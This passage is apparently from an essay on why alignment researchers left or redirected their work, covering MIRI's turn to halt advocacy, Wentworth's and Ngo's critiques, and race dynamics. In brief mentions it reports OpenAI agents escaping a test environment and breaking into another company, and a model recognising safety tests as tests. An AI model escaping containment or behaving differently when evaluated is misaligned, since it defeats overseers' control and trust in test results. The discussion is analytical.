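First, MIRI now had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

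The second reason was that MIRI had more hope in governments. ChatGPT had got many people talking about AI, and in early 2023 Yudkowsky gave a podcast interview and then wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, warned publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended the Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

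Pessimism about research probably would not have produced the new strategy by itself. MIRI's leaders had been very pessimistic about alignment research since at least 2020, which left them regrouping for two years. In the four-factor model, their estimate of research's chances of success had already fallen, and the alternative to research improved in 2023. Even so, Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, and he chose it because every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

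A halt also fits Soares's deadline argument better than a new research project would, because a successful halt would postpone the deadline. MIRI's fallback was an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means that governments would need to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

### Timelines and smarter humans

In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. The majority said in less than ten years. The median answer was 9 years, and one answer of 52 years pulled the mean up to 14.6. MIRI did not say in its announcement how many took part.

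The poll's median of nine years put AGI in 2032. MIRI started its main research programme in 2017 and judged it largely a failure after nearly four years, so nine years would have allowed about two more attempts of that length. MIRI's staff later wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that they could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Such AI is probably harder to achieve than the AGI in the poll, so MIRI's timelines do not seem to have lengthened.

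Soares and Yudkowsky had a further reason to give up on technical work. They believed that humanity should not attempt alignment until it had enhanced human cognition, for example by uploading, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. They thought the resulting smarter people could then work out how to align AI. Bourgon noted that others at MIRI had different levels of hope about research.

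Readers of the announcement asked how this fitted with the campaign for a halt. One wondered whether MIRI should put its marginal effort into uploading, and argued that if a pause might be short or fragile, somebody should train uploading researchers now so they would be ready to use it. Another replied that uploading was many decades away and dangerous AI probably only a few years. If that is right, Soares and Yudkowsky's plan needs a halt of decades, considerably more than a pause to let alignment research catch up.

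### Lisa Thiergart's dissent

MIRI published an objection from Lisa Thiergart, a member of its staff, in a footnote to the announcement. She agreed that MIRI could help with communication and policy in the short term, but thought its greater comparative advantage over the medium and long term was research. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people for empirical work.

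She proposed technical research that would help regulators, such as work on safety standards and on how to write rules around measurements of AI systems, rather than continuing the old programme unchanged. She most wanted to reach regulators, decision-makers at AI companies and scientific advisers to governments. She thought they lacked technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, more than philosophical arguments addressed to the public. She also expected to achieve more by influencing AI companies and building consensus among researchers than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

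Thiergart and Bourgon therefore disagreed about MIRI's particular strengths and about how soon governments would act. Someone could share all of MIRI's pessimism about solving alignment in time and still agree with Thiergart. A reader raised a similar doubt, asking how confident Bourgon was that a foundational research organisation could make a difference in policy. MIRI did adopt part of what Thiergart wanted by setting up a Technical Governance Team, which studies questions such as whether governments could monitor the computing power that companies use for advanced AI.

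### The agent foundations team leaves

The agent foundations team had kept its size through the regrouping, although MIRI did not try to expand it. At the end of June 2024 the whole team left, including Scott Garrabrant, one of its leading researchers. MIRI explained that as AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in the time available.

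MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and manages money for a project that is not a charity itself. The leaders praised the team's work as "stellar" but decided that parting ways made the most sense.

One critic found it hard to understand why MIRI would not sponsor research on problems that somebody will eventually have to solve, since a halt is only worth having if people use the extra time for something. The critic added that even if Soares and Yudkowsky got their wish and a smarter generation took over, that generation would presumably want as much earlier work as possible. A MIRI employee answered that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders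 did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it. The employee personally thought it was good on balance that the research existed.

Another outsider had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed his mind after talking to the team. He thought the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than working for an organisation that did not believe in their work. For some weeks he had been helping them look for a fiscal sponsor and advising them on forming a new organisation. The researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, and he thought the most likely short-term result was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers.

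In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski described the same events from inside the team. By then he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The discussions that led to the decision had used up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, and grant applications and job-hunting took more of it afterwards. He had no funding yet, so he opened an account on Patreon, where supporters can pay him monthly.

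Demski still believed in the work, and several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly what he had been doing. His main research is on "tiling agents". An AI that can modify itself or build a successor might lose the properties that made it safe, and Demski wants to know under what conditions it would choose to preserve them. An agent cannot predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do, so it has to base its trust on general principles, such as an understanding of the successor's goals. Demski hopes to use the same results to work out when humans can justifiably trust an AI.

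He had become disillusioned with secrecy. Working on highly secret research had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he found it hard to see how it could do any good. People at MIRI had assumed that something would happen if they came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. He also thought that secrecy slowed research down a lot because nobody outside could respond to it, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public.

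If Demski is right, secrecy may have contributed to the failure of the 2017 programme, which would fit Soares's first explanation, that MIRI had carried out the work badly. Demski had just lost his job at MIRI, an obvious reason to be critical of it, but he didn't use the point to defend the abandoned programme or to attack the decision to let him go.

Soares and Yudkowsky kept their jobs after losing confidence in agent foundations. Demski still had confidence in the work when he lost his job. He continued his research, and MIRI said the rest of the team would also continue as independent researchers.

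### Budget, book and donations

MIRI shrank only briefly under the new strategy. MIRI (2025) put its spending for the year at about $7.1 million, close to its 2020 level. It employed about seven people full time on communication, including Soares and Yudkowsky, alongside the Technical Governance Team. MIRI's middle estimate for 2026 spending was $8 million, including about $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. Most of that research was now on governance, though a small amount of technical alignment research continued in-house. MIRI's recruits had also changed, and Stewart (2025), in *MIRI Newsletter 124*, introduced one who had been Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council.

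MIRI's largest project of 2025 was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list, and reviews were divided. Its endorsers included Bengio, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. MIRI said the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

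In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, without knowing how many of the people who had funded alignment research would fund its policy and communication work. It aimed for $6 million and raised about $3.4 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 individual donors gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $1.6 million, the maximum it had promised in matching funds. The 155 previous donors gave 62% of the individual money and 195 new donors gave the rest, so the change of strategy had not driven away all the old supporters.

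MIRI announced in June 2026 that it had since received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. MIRI's *Top Contributors* list shows $15.9 million in total from Open Philanthropy, the largest recent donor. With the $10 million MIRI had expected to have left at the end of 2025, the new money comes to about $26 million, or a little over three years' spending at the 2026 rate.

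The policy work has become more specific. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Technical Governance Team compared several ways the world might handle advanced AI. In one, governments continue to regulate lightly, and in another, countries restrain each other by threatening sabotage. The team concluded that every option except an off switch followed by a halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It then drafted an annotated international agreement for such a halt. In an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares proposed that the United States and China treat advanced AI chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thought an agreement between the two would be enough to stop anyone else from going ahead alone.

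By mid-2026 MIRI was running AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service, and its governance researchers had six papers accepted for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It had also published an article in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, calling on the US government to lead a global halt. That autumn Aaron Scher of the governance team wrote a policy statement, which MIRI published with endorsements from Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky.

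### How anyone could tell whether the move was right

If the campaign fails, that will be very weak evidence about whether the decision was right. Suppose MIRI thinks policy work has a 2% chance of bringing about a halt and a critic thinks the chance is 0.5%. Failure would barely favour the critic's estimate, since MIRI puts its probability at 98% and the critic at 99.5%. Success would favour MIRI's estimate by four to one. Judging the choice before the outcome is known means looking for earlier signs that governments are moving towards a halt and that MIRI has contributed.

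Governments have moved further than most people would have predicted in 2020. In September, Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain. According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to promote an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

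But these are still only bills, and the US president opposes them. Trump had told the United Nations the day before that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In late November members of Congress were still demanding a pause and a ban, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. Thiergart had doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years, and with about a month of the three years left, she appears to have been right about the United States. AI companies have shifted too, as she hoped they might. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause frontier AI, and in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" its development. MIRI's aim is much more demanding. According to *MIRI 2024 Communications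 Strategy*, only a worldwide shutdown of frontier development will prevent disaster.

It is even harder to say how much of the movement is due to MIRI, because much of it might have happened anyway. The bills followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into another company. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Andrea Miotti, who runs a separate non-profit called ControlAI, credits Coxon with waking up lawmakers around the world. ControlAI had also been giving congressional offices its own draft of a ban.

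MIRI can reply that it planned for this. In January 2024 Bourgon argued that even if policymakers were not ready to listen, early groundwork could become useful after a major AI disaster short of extinction. The incidents of 2026 are a fairly good test of that argument. The argument would gain support if legislators or diplomats took up MIRI's draft agreement or its proposals for monitoring chips, or if officials said publicly that its briefings had changed their position. So far the evidence is weaker. MIRI says that several members of Congress told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but it does not name them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) mentions that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January.

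The case for the move also depends on whether MIRI was right to be so pessimistic about technical work. In the discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, one commenter quoted Clara Collier's review of the book, in which she complained that AI had changed completely since 2008 while MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same. The commenter asked why MIRI's case did not depend on how modern AI works. The MIRI employee answered that the type of AI had never been central to the argument. In Yudkowsky's view, any system powerful enough to do what people want from it is far easier to build without concern for human welfare than with it. If that is wrong, and researchers find a reliable way to align superintelligence with ordinary methods, MIRI will have abandoned research just when it could have been useful, and a halt would needlessly delay the benefits of AI.

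Success by Demski or his former colleagues would suggest that MIRI's leaders were wrong about agent foundations in particular, though the mistake would have done less harm because the researchers carried on without them.

Another commenter on the fundraiser asked MIRI which of its past projects had been "home runs" and how it could tell. The employee named the book and the agent foundations research, whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee had little to say about how to evaluate future projects, because MIRI intended to try things it had never tried before, and wrote that donors who wanted a specific, measurable product should give MIRI less. MIRI does seem to want better measurements. It said in its fundraising appeal that it needed to hire someone to find out which of its arguments and types of communication were working.

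## Judging that the whole field is stalled

MIRI's leaders had lost faith in other groups' work as well as their own, which is a much stronger judgment than Google DeepMind's team made about sparse autoencoders. Experiments can directly support the claim that one method failed, but no single experiment can test the claim that the field is not approaching the hard part of the problem, because that depends on what everyone is working on and which part is hard.

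Judging that the whole field is stalled also rules out switching agendas as an alternative to leaving. For the pessimist in the earlier example, another agenda is worth more than the outside job only if its chance of success is above 4%, since at 4% the two are equal (0.5 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00001). If the pessimist puts every existing agenda below 4%, the outside job is worth more than any of them.

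Researchers who think the whole field is stalled might still start something new. If almost nobody is working on the hard part, someone who does may account for a much larger share of any progress. If that share is 0.01 instead of 0.001, a 0.4% chance of success is enough to match the outside job. Someone who believes the field is stalled can therefore either leave or stay and work nearly alone, depending on whether they see a way to begin.

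### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argues that most alignment researchers work on problems because they are easy, and neglect the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would become a mature science with shared problems and methods, and that progress would then speed up a lot, but by December 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead".

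His main explanation is a selection effect. He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on alignment. Alice studies "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't trust their sensors. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their results matter.

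Wentworth applies the same reasoning to companies. A chief executive who wants to reach AGI first and needs a safety strategy will tend to pick the safety thinker whose views are easiest to reconcile with racing.

He also thinks individuals avoid hard problems without noticing. His third character, Carol, sees that tampered sensors could hide an AI's failures, so developers could not find and fix them by trial and error. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees no way to start, and within seconds goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the switch, perhaps by telling herself that the easier version will help a little or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one.

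Wentworth mostly blamed recruitment. Newcomers had come mainly through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thought typical science and engineering undergraduates knew too little to make progress on the central problems, which he believed required roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist. He wanted to recruit physicists and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

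The essay gives reasons why researchers might choose easy problems, but it does not show that these are the wrong problems. Wentworth says he mostly takes that for granted and refers readers to other posts for the argument. He also accepts that, on his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. People like Bob would prosper in a healthy field too, since scientists usually work where they can get results.

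A later reviewer on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish, objected that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers rightly prioritising tractable problems. The reviewer also said Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of MATS fellows. Leo Gao, another commenter, had pointed out that in many fields most work is bad and a few people do good work anyway. If so, alignment could succeed even if most projects are worthless. A more favourable reviewer found the parts about recruitment and avoidance insightful, but thought people with good research taste could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the central problem directly.

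The claim about avoidance is especially hard to test. Wentworth says that people who avoid a hard problem will always find a new rationalisation if someone argues them out of the old one, but a researcher with a good reason for starting on an easier problem would look the same. The selection claim is easier to check, for example by comparing how people fared after beginning with problems like Alice's or like Bob's.

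### What Wentworth did next

Unlike Alice in his story, Wentworth did not leave alignment research. At the end of 2024 he put the chance of a good outcome below 50% and decided that he and his collaborator would have to do more of the work themselves. He estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track.

In *The Plan* (2025), his next annual update, he was still working on "natural abstraction", the idea that the world makes some concepts more useful than others, whatever kind of mind uses them. His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer soon loses all useful information about the starting conditions except what the collisions conserve. A person, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to predict the gas from its total energy, the number of molecules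 and the volume. If human concepts are natural in this way, researchers might be able to find them inside an AI and use them to specify its goal.

The main result so far is a mathematical object called a natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ describe two parts of a system, such as two regions of the gas. A variable Λ is a natural latent if one can work out Λ from either part alone, and if the parts tell an observer nothing more about each other once Λ is known:

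P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The energy of the gas roughly meets both conditions. Natural latents identify which information matters at a distance, but they are much less help in working out how to represent it or what laws connect the resulting variables. Wentworth wrote that he was looking for the next foothold and did not yet know what it would look like.

One commenter thought the project was making little progress given how close Wentworth had seemed to think he was. The commenter, who had not followed the work closely since summer 2024, compared it to Aristotelian science because it went straight from a few examples to a general theory. They also doubted that concepts such as love and humour would be natural for an AI, since these may depend on how human minds are built. Wentworth and his collaborator spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on the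 theory, and later called this a major mistake because it hadn't worked and had taught them little.

Wentworth is working on what he considers the hard part, but outsiders have few results by which to judge whether he is making progress. Even so, Duleba began full-time technical alignment research with him on 1 January (*Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, 2026). She was spending more time studying than producing new ideas, and a few hours of his explanations gave her about a week of material to study.

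### Progress that went into capabilities

Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers have achieved a great deal, but that much of it was progress in AI capabilities (what AI systems can do). Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and has since left both. He says the alignment community's stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but he thinks the community helped the leading companies do nearly the reverse.

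Much of Ngo's evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Christiano, Irving and others saw this as a first step towards "scalable oversight", ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. At OpenAI, RLHF led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better. Some alignment researchers there also worked on WebGPT, which could browse the internet, partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into AI, but according to Ngo, the next step in scalable oversight more or less never came.

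Ngo tells a similar story about the other two companies. Irving moved to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model in 2020, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Ngo considers Sparrow important for Google's later Gemini models. Anthropic presented its first paper, about building a general language assistant, as a direct attempt to tackle alignment. Ngo finds this absurd because the company was inventing the assistant it proposed to align.

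Ngo also criticises the "overhang" argument, a common defence of such work. The argument is that making an easy improvement now could be safer than leaving it unused, because developers might later adopt it all at once and cause a dangerous jump. He objects that people used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding in turn. Each time they assumed that something else would limit progress later, until almost nothing was left that could.

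Christiano replied that RLHF was not very important for ChatGPT, and that training the model on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect. Ngo cites an OpenAI result in which people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. This counts against Christiano only if the larger model had already been trained on good examples, as Ngo believes it had. Beth Barnes, another researcher, told Ngo that the smaller model had probably adapted too closely to its raters' tastes.

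Ngo accepts that other developers could have built large language models without OpenAI, but says that many of the most likely rivals also employed people motivated by alignment, who were telling themselves the same thing. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He concludes more firmly that nobody should trust people with great power if they tend to produce the opposite of what they say they want. A reader of his series suggested a simpler explanation, that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment. If so, the field might not have had a much better option.

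Even if Ngo's history is accurate, it does not show that alignment research has stalled, because the same method can make a model both more useful and better behaved. He argues that RLHF mattered commercially by citing an early Bing chatbot that had not been trained with it and gave "fairly unhinged" answers, but this example is also some evidence that RLHF improved behaviour. His history is more relevant to the value of staying, because the four-factor estimate leaves out harms such as speeding up AI.

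Ngo has not left the subject either. He still thinks that alignment is a real and extremely important problem, and that most intellectual progress on it comes from people close to the existing community. But he no longer wants to promote the field broadly or defer to its consensus on what research will help. He favours work that aims at deep scientific understanding, done by people willing to give up money and prestige, and he is excited about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks. He has also continued to train researchers. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a mathematical study of how people can end up in bad equilibria with their future selves, came out of a MATS project he mentored.

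Following Ngo's advice may put researchers at a disadvantage. A commenter from the research group ACS said that in early 2023 it had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thinking. The group kept quiet about these ideas and went on with theory. The commenter wrote that nobody gives credit for steps not taken, and that the group had trouble keeping people and raising money. Wentworth's selection effect would therefore also work against researchers who took Ngo's advice.

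### Ambitious agendas without a large payoff

*Have we already lost?* (April 2026) asks whether AI catastrophe has become both likely and out of the AI safety community's control. The series judges the community against the plan that its author believed the community was following in mid-2024. The author had helped write the original proposal for companies to make scaling conditional on safety tests.

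That plan was to buy time through voluntary commitments by companies, develop AI systems good enough to help with research, and use them to solve the remaining technical and policy problems. Researchers would have to keep those systems aligned or under control, but their methods only had to work on models that could make research two or three times as productive, not on a superintelligence.

The second post, *Have we already lost?* (2026), reports that ambitious technical research has largely not paid off. Mechanistic interpretability, ARC's work, singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how networks learn) and attempts to build AI scientists that do not act as agents all continue, but none "has really paid off in a massive way". Its other reasons for pessimism include weaker commitments from developers, a hostile US administration and the concentration of safety talent at Anthropic.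 The author also thought that AI might do nearly all coding by 2028.

Two years without a major success is weak evidence against such agendas. Suppose four agendas each have an independent 10% chance of a major success, spread evenly over ten years. Each then has about a 2% chance of succeeding in the first two years, and the chance that none does is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. No major success by then is the expected result even if the agendas are as promising as their supporters believe. The 2024 plan also didn't depend on them succeeding that soon. It treated mechanistic interpretability as infeasible at the time, to be prepared for AI systems to work on later. The shorter timelines are worse news, because they reduce the chance that a slow agenda will finish.

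A commenter on the opening post also thought it described the plan of people around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, more than the whole field's. Others had worked to keep different plans possible, so the failure of parts of this plan does not mean the whole field has failed.

The third post, *Have we already lost?* (2026), answers no. Its main technical reason is that improvised, experimental methods of alignment and control have kept working on more capable models than some people expected. In April the author thought that many test results probably still reflected real behaviour, that models were bad at acting covertly with little prompting, and that their written reasoning was still honest enough to be useful for monitoring. The author had seen no attempts to sabotage an AI company's own work, and no sign of models coherently pursuing particular goals of their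 own. Some of this has become less convincing since OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, although that was not sabotage of OpenAI's research.

Answering no did not mean keeping the old plan. The author intended to outline a new one in the next day's post.

### Whether researchers think the field is on track

The alignment researchers whom Berg and colleagues surveyed in 2024 also generally doubted that the field was on track, so these three writers may not be unusually gloomy. That result is now two years old and predates much of the recent progress in AI, but nobody appears to have surveyed the field on this question since.

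"On track" also combines beliefs about how fast alignment is advancing and when the solution has to be ready. A researcher might answer no because they think the field is getting nowhere, as Wentworth does, or because they think it is doing well but has only three years left. A better survey would ask separately whether the respondent's own agenda was advancing, whether anyone was making progress on the hardest part, and whether a solution would be ready in time.

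More recent statements come from individuals and organisations, so they can't show how common a view is. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, describes a new organisation called Sequent, whose founders think superintelligence may arrive in the next few years and say it is unclear whether alignment will be ready by then. They think experimental work at AI companies probably won't give anyone confidence, before a superintelligence is trained, that things will go well. They doubt that the field is on track and have responded by trying to expand it. Sequent wants to raise $100–150 million at first and grow to 40–80 full-time staff within a couple of years, so that it can pursue many lines of research in parallel.

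### What counts as progress

Some measures of alignment have clearly improved. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that as models have become more capable, they have also become more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But it says alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes that come with more capable models, so it does not conclude that alignment is solved. Others think current models are already well aligned.

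AI systems have also started to do some of the research. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten target alignment failures. This is the kind of help from AI that was hoped for in the 2024 plan, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole field is stalled. But people can assign a failure to an automated researcher only if they have already identified it, and Wentworth worries most about failures that people would be unable to detect.

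Automated research may also help less in everyday use than in a study. Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) describes a system that its alignment team built to speed up its own work. The system was not valuable for that, though it was useful for collecting examples of how automated alignment research goes wrong. This finding is compatible with better results in a study, since an AI might fix well-defined problems without saving much time for researchers who are still deciding what to work on.

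Critics and defenders would still disagree even if every automated experiment succeeded, because they expect different things from alignment research. Under the 2024 plan, each improvement in today's models counts as progress, because the aim is to keep AI systems reliable long enough for them to take over more of the research. Wentworth accepts that people may have to hand some work to AI if timelines are short, but he expects human understanding to be the main limit, because someone has to tell real progress from plausible-looking rubbish. For him, a better-behaved model is progress only if it helps people understand something that will still hold for far more capable systems.

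Another reason Ngo discounts automated research is that training a model to be better at alignment research is very similar to training it to be better at capabilities research. He therefore expects this work to speed up AI development more than its supporters expect. He has a similar worry about AI systems that help people judge work that is currently hard to verify. He thinks these methods may be good enough to produce valuable training data for current models but not to oversee much more capable ones.

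Better scores on existing tests are unlikely to settle whether the field is stalled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on Anthropic's tests partly because it recognised them as tests, so defenders who trust the scores can overestimate progress. Critics can make the opposite mistake by dismissing every improvement as superficial, which would make their claim impossible to refute. A fairer test would be whether researchers can use a method on one generation of models to predict how a much more capable generation will misbehave. If the predictions were right, critics would have some of the lasting understanding they say is missing, and defenders could use them to decide which safeguards to build. Repeated failure would be evidence that the methods stop working as models improve.

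## Judging technical work futile because of the race

Someone can think that alignment research is going well and still decide it is pointless. The companies building advanced AI might finish before the researchers do, or might ignore the results because using them would let a rival get ahead. People who object to "the race" may mean either of these, and some also mean that alignment researchers make the race worse. Some of these beliefs are reasons to leave the field, while others are only reasons to change employer or choose different projects.

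### Four claims about the race

Someone who believes that solutions will come too late should lower their estimate of *success*, which was 0.1 for the imaginary researcher in the earlier example. Suppose that 0.1 chance is spread evenly over ten years and the race leaves only three. Success falls to 0.03, and the value of staying falls from 0.000025 to 0.0000075, which is less than the 0.00001 available in another job. Colleagues whose work could succeed within two years would see no drop, so the same belief about the race can give one person a good reason to leave without giving their colleagues any.

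If developers won't accept the drawbacks of using a solution, *uptake* will be lower. A safeguard may use extra computing power, delay a release or make a model refuse requests that customers want answered. Researchers call these drawbacks the alignment tax, and a company with a long lead can accept more of them than one whose rival is a few weeks behind. If the other numbers stay the same, the researcher should take the other job only if uptake falls from 0.5 to below 0.2.

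Milder doubts about time and uptake can add up. The value of staying is 0.000015 if the race leaves six years, and the same if it leaves the full ten but cuts uptake to 0.3. Neither change alone justifies leaving, but together they reduce the value to 0.000009, just below that of the other job. Someone who says vaguely that the race makes the work futile may be combining mild doubts in this way.

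If safety research speeds up the race, the speedup lowers none of the four factors directly, but its harm must be subtracted from their product. The main evidence for a speedup is Ngo's history of RLHF. Even a tiny effect could matter. If each year by which AGI arrives sooner raised the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, a researcher whose work brought AGI forward by eleven hours would do as much harm as the imaginary researcher does good. Nobody can measure one person's effect on timelines that precisely, so a worried researcher has to judge by the type of work, for example by asking whether it would make an AI product more useful.

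A单 project is unlikely to suffer equally from low uptake and from speeding up the race. Companies most readily adopt safety methods that also improve their products, as RLHF did, and those methods are the most likely to speed up the race. A method with no commercial use adds little to the race, but someone has to persuade a company to pay for it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to claim that safety and capability do not inherently conflict. The executives point out that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. If they are right, researchers can worry less about uptake but have more reason to share Ngo's concern.

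Another claimed harm is that a researcher's presence lends a company undeserved credibility. Regulators, customers and job applicants may trust a company more because respected alignment researchers work there. This harm would come from the choice of employer rather than the research, so the same people could do similar research at a university or a non-profit without causing it, provided they did not need access to the company's models.

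A reputation for safety can help a company build more capable AI by attracting people who improve its models. Jacob Coxon, for example, did research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because Anthropic was known for taking safety more seriously. Anthropic's alignment researchers had presumably helped to earn that reputation.

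Critics also dispute whether Anthropic deserves its reputation. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the argument that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it said advanced that frontier.

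A safety researcher at a company may also say less in public than they believe. If someone privately wishes the world would stop building more powerful AI but avoids saying so in interviews, listeners may conclude that people inside the company are fairly comfortable with building it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he was joining to help design the character of the company's Claude models. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, but said he spoke only for himself. Readers cannot tell whether he would have written it differently without an employer to consider.

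But withdrawing credibility may not slow a company much. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said the previous August that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term risks had left. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It might have moved even faster if they had stayed and lent it credibility, but their departure did not stop it and left fewer people inside to object.

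### What four people said when they left

Steven Adler made the argument about time most directly. He had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, left in late 2024 and announced his departure on 27 January 2025. In his post, which Nolan quotes, he wrote that no lab had a solution to alignment and that "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time". He said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to need his retirement savings.

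Adler also explained why companies might not use safety methods even if they wanted to. He said they were stuck in a "really bad equilibrium", which in game theory is a situation where nobody can do better by changing course alone. A company may sincerely want to develop AGI responsibly, but its rivals can still cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. Adler hoped the labs would be candid about the regulation needed to stop this. He did not call alignment research futile, and his remark about time implies that slowing down would make it more likely to succeed.

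Richard Ngo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is weaker evidence for the race argument, even though he later wrote that alignment research had sped up AI. He told colleagues that his decision had "no single main driver", according to Data Center Dynamics. He had unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He thought OpenAI was on track to make AGI, but had gradually realised how much harder it was to contribute to the other part of its mission, making AGI go well.

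Ngo was describing doubts about OpenAI. He may have thought that his work there was less likely to influence what the company did. But Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported that he planned to do mostly independent research on AI governance and alignment next, so he left the company but stayed in the field. Jan Leike had done much the same earlier that year, saying that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He now leads alignment research at Anthropic.

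Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 does not belong with these cases. In his letter, which Hawley (2026) reprints in full in *A 'World in Peril'*, he says neither that alignment research is futile nor that companies are racing. He writes that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic. He had studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, and had developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into production. He had also written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Paddo (2026), in the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, nonetheless groups his resignation with Leike's and Coxon's and says they gave the same warning.

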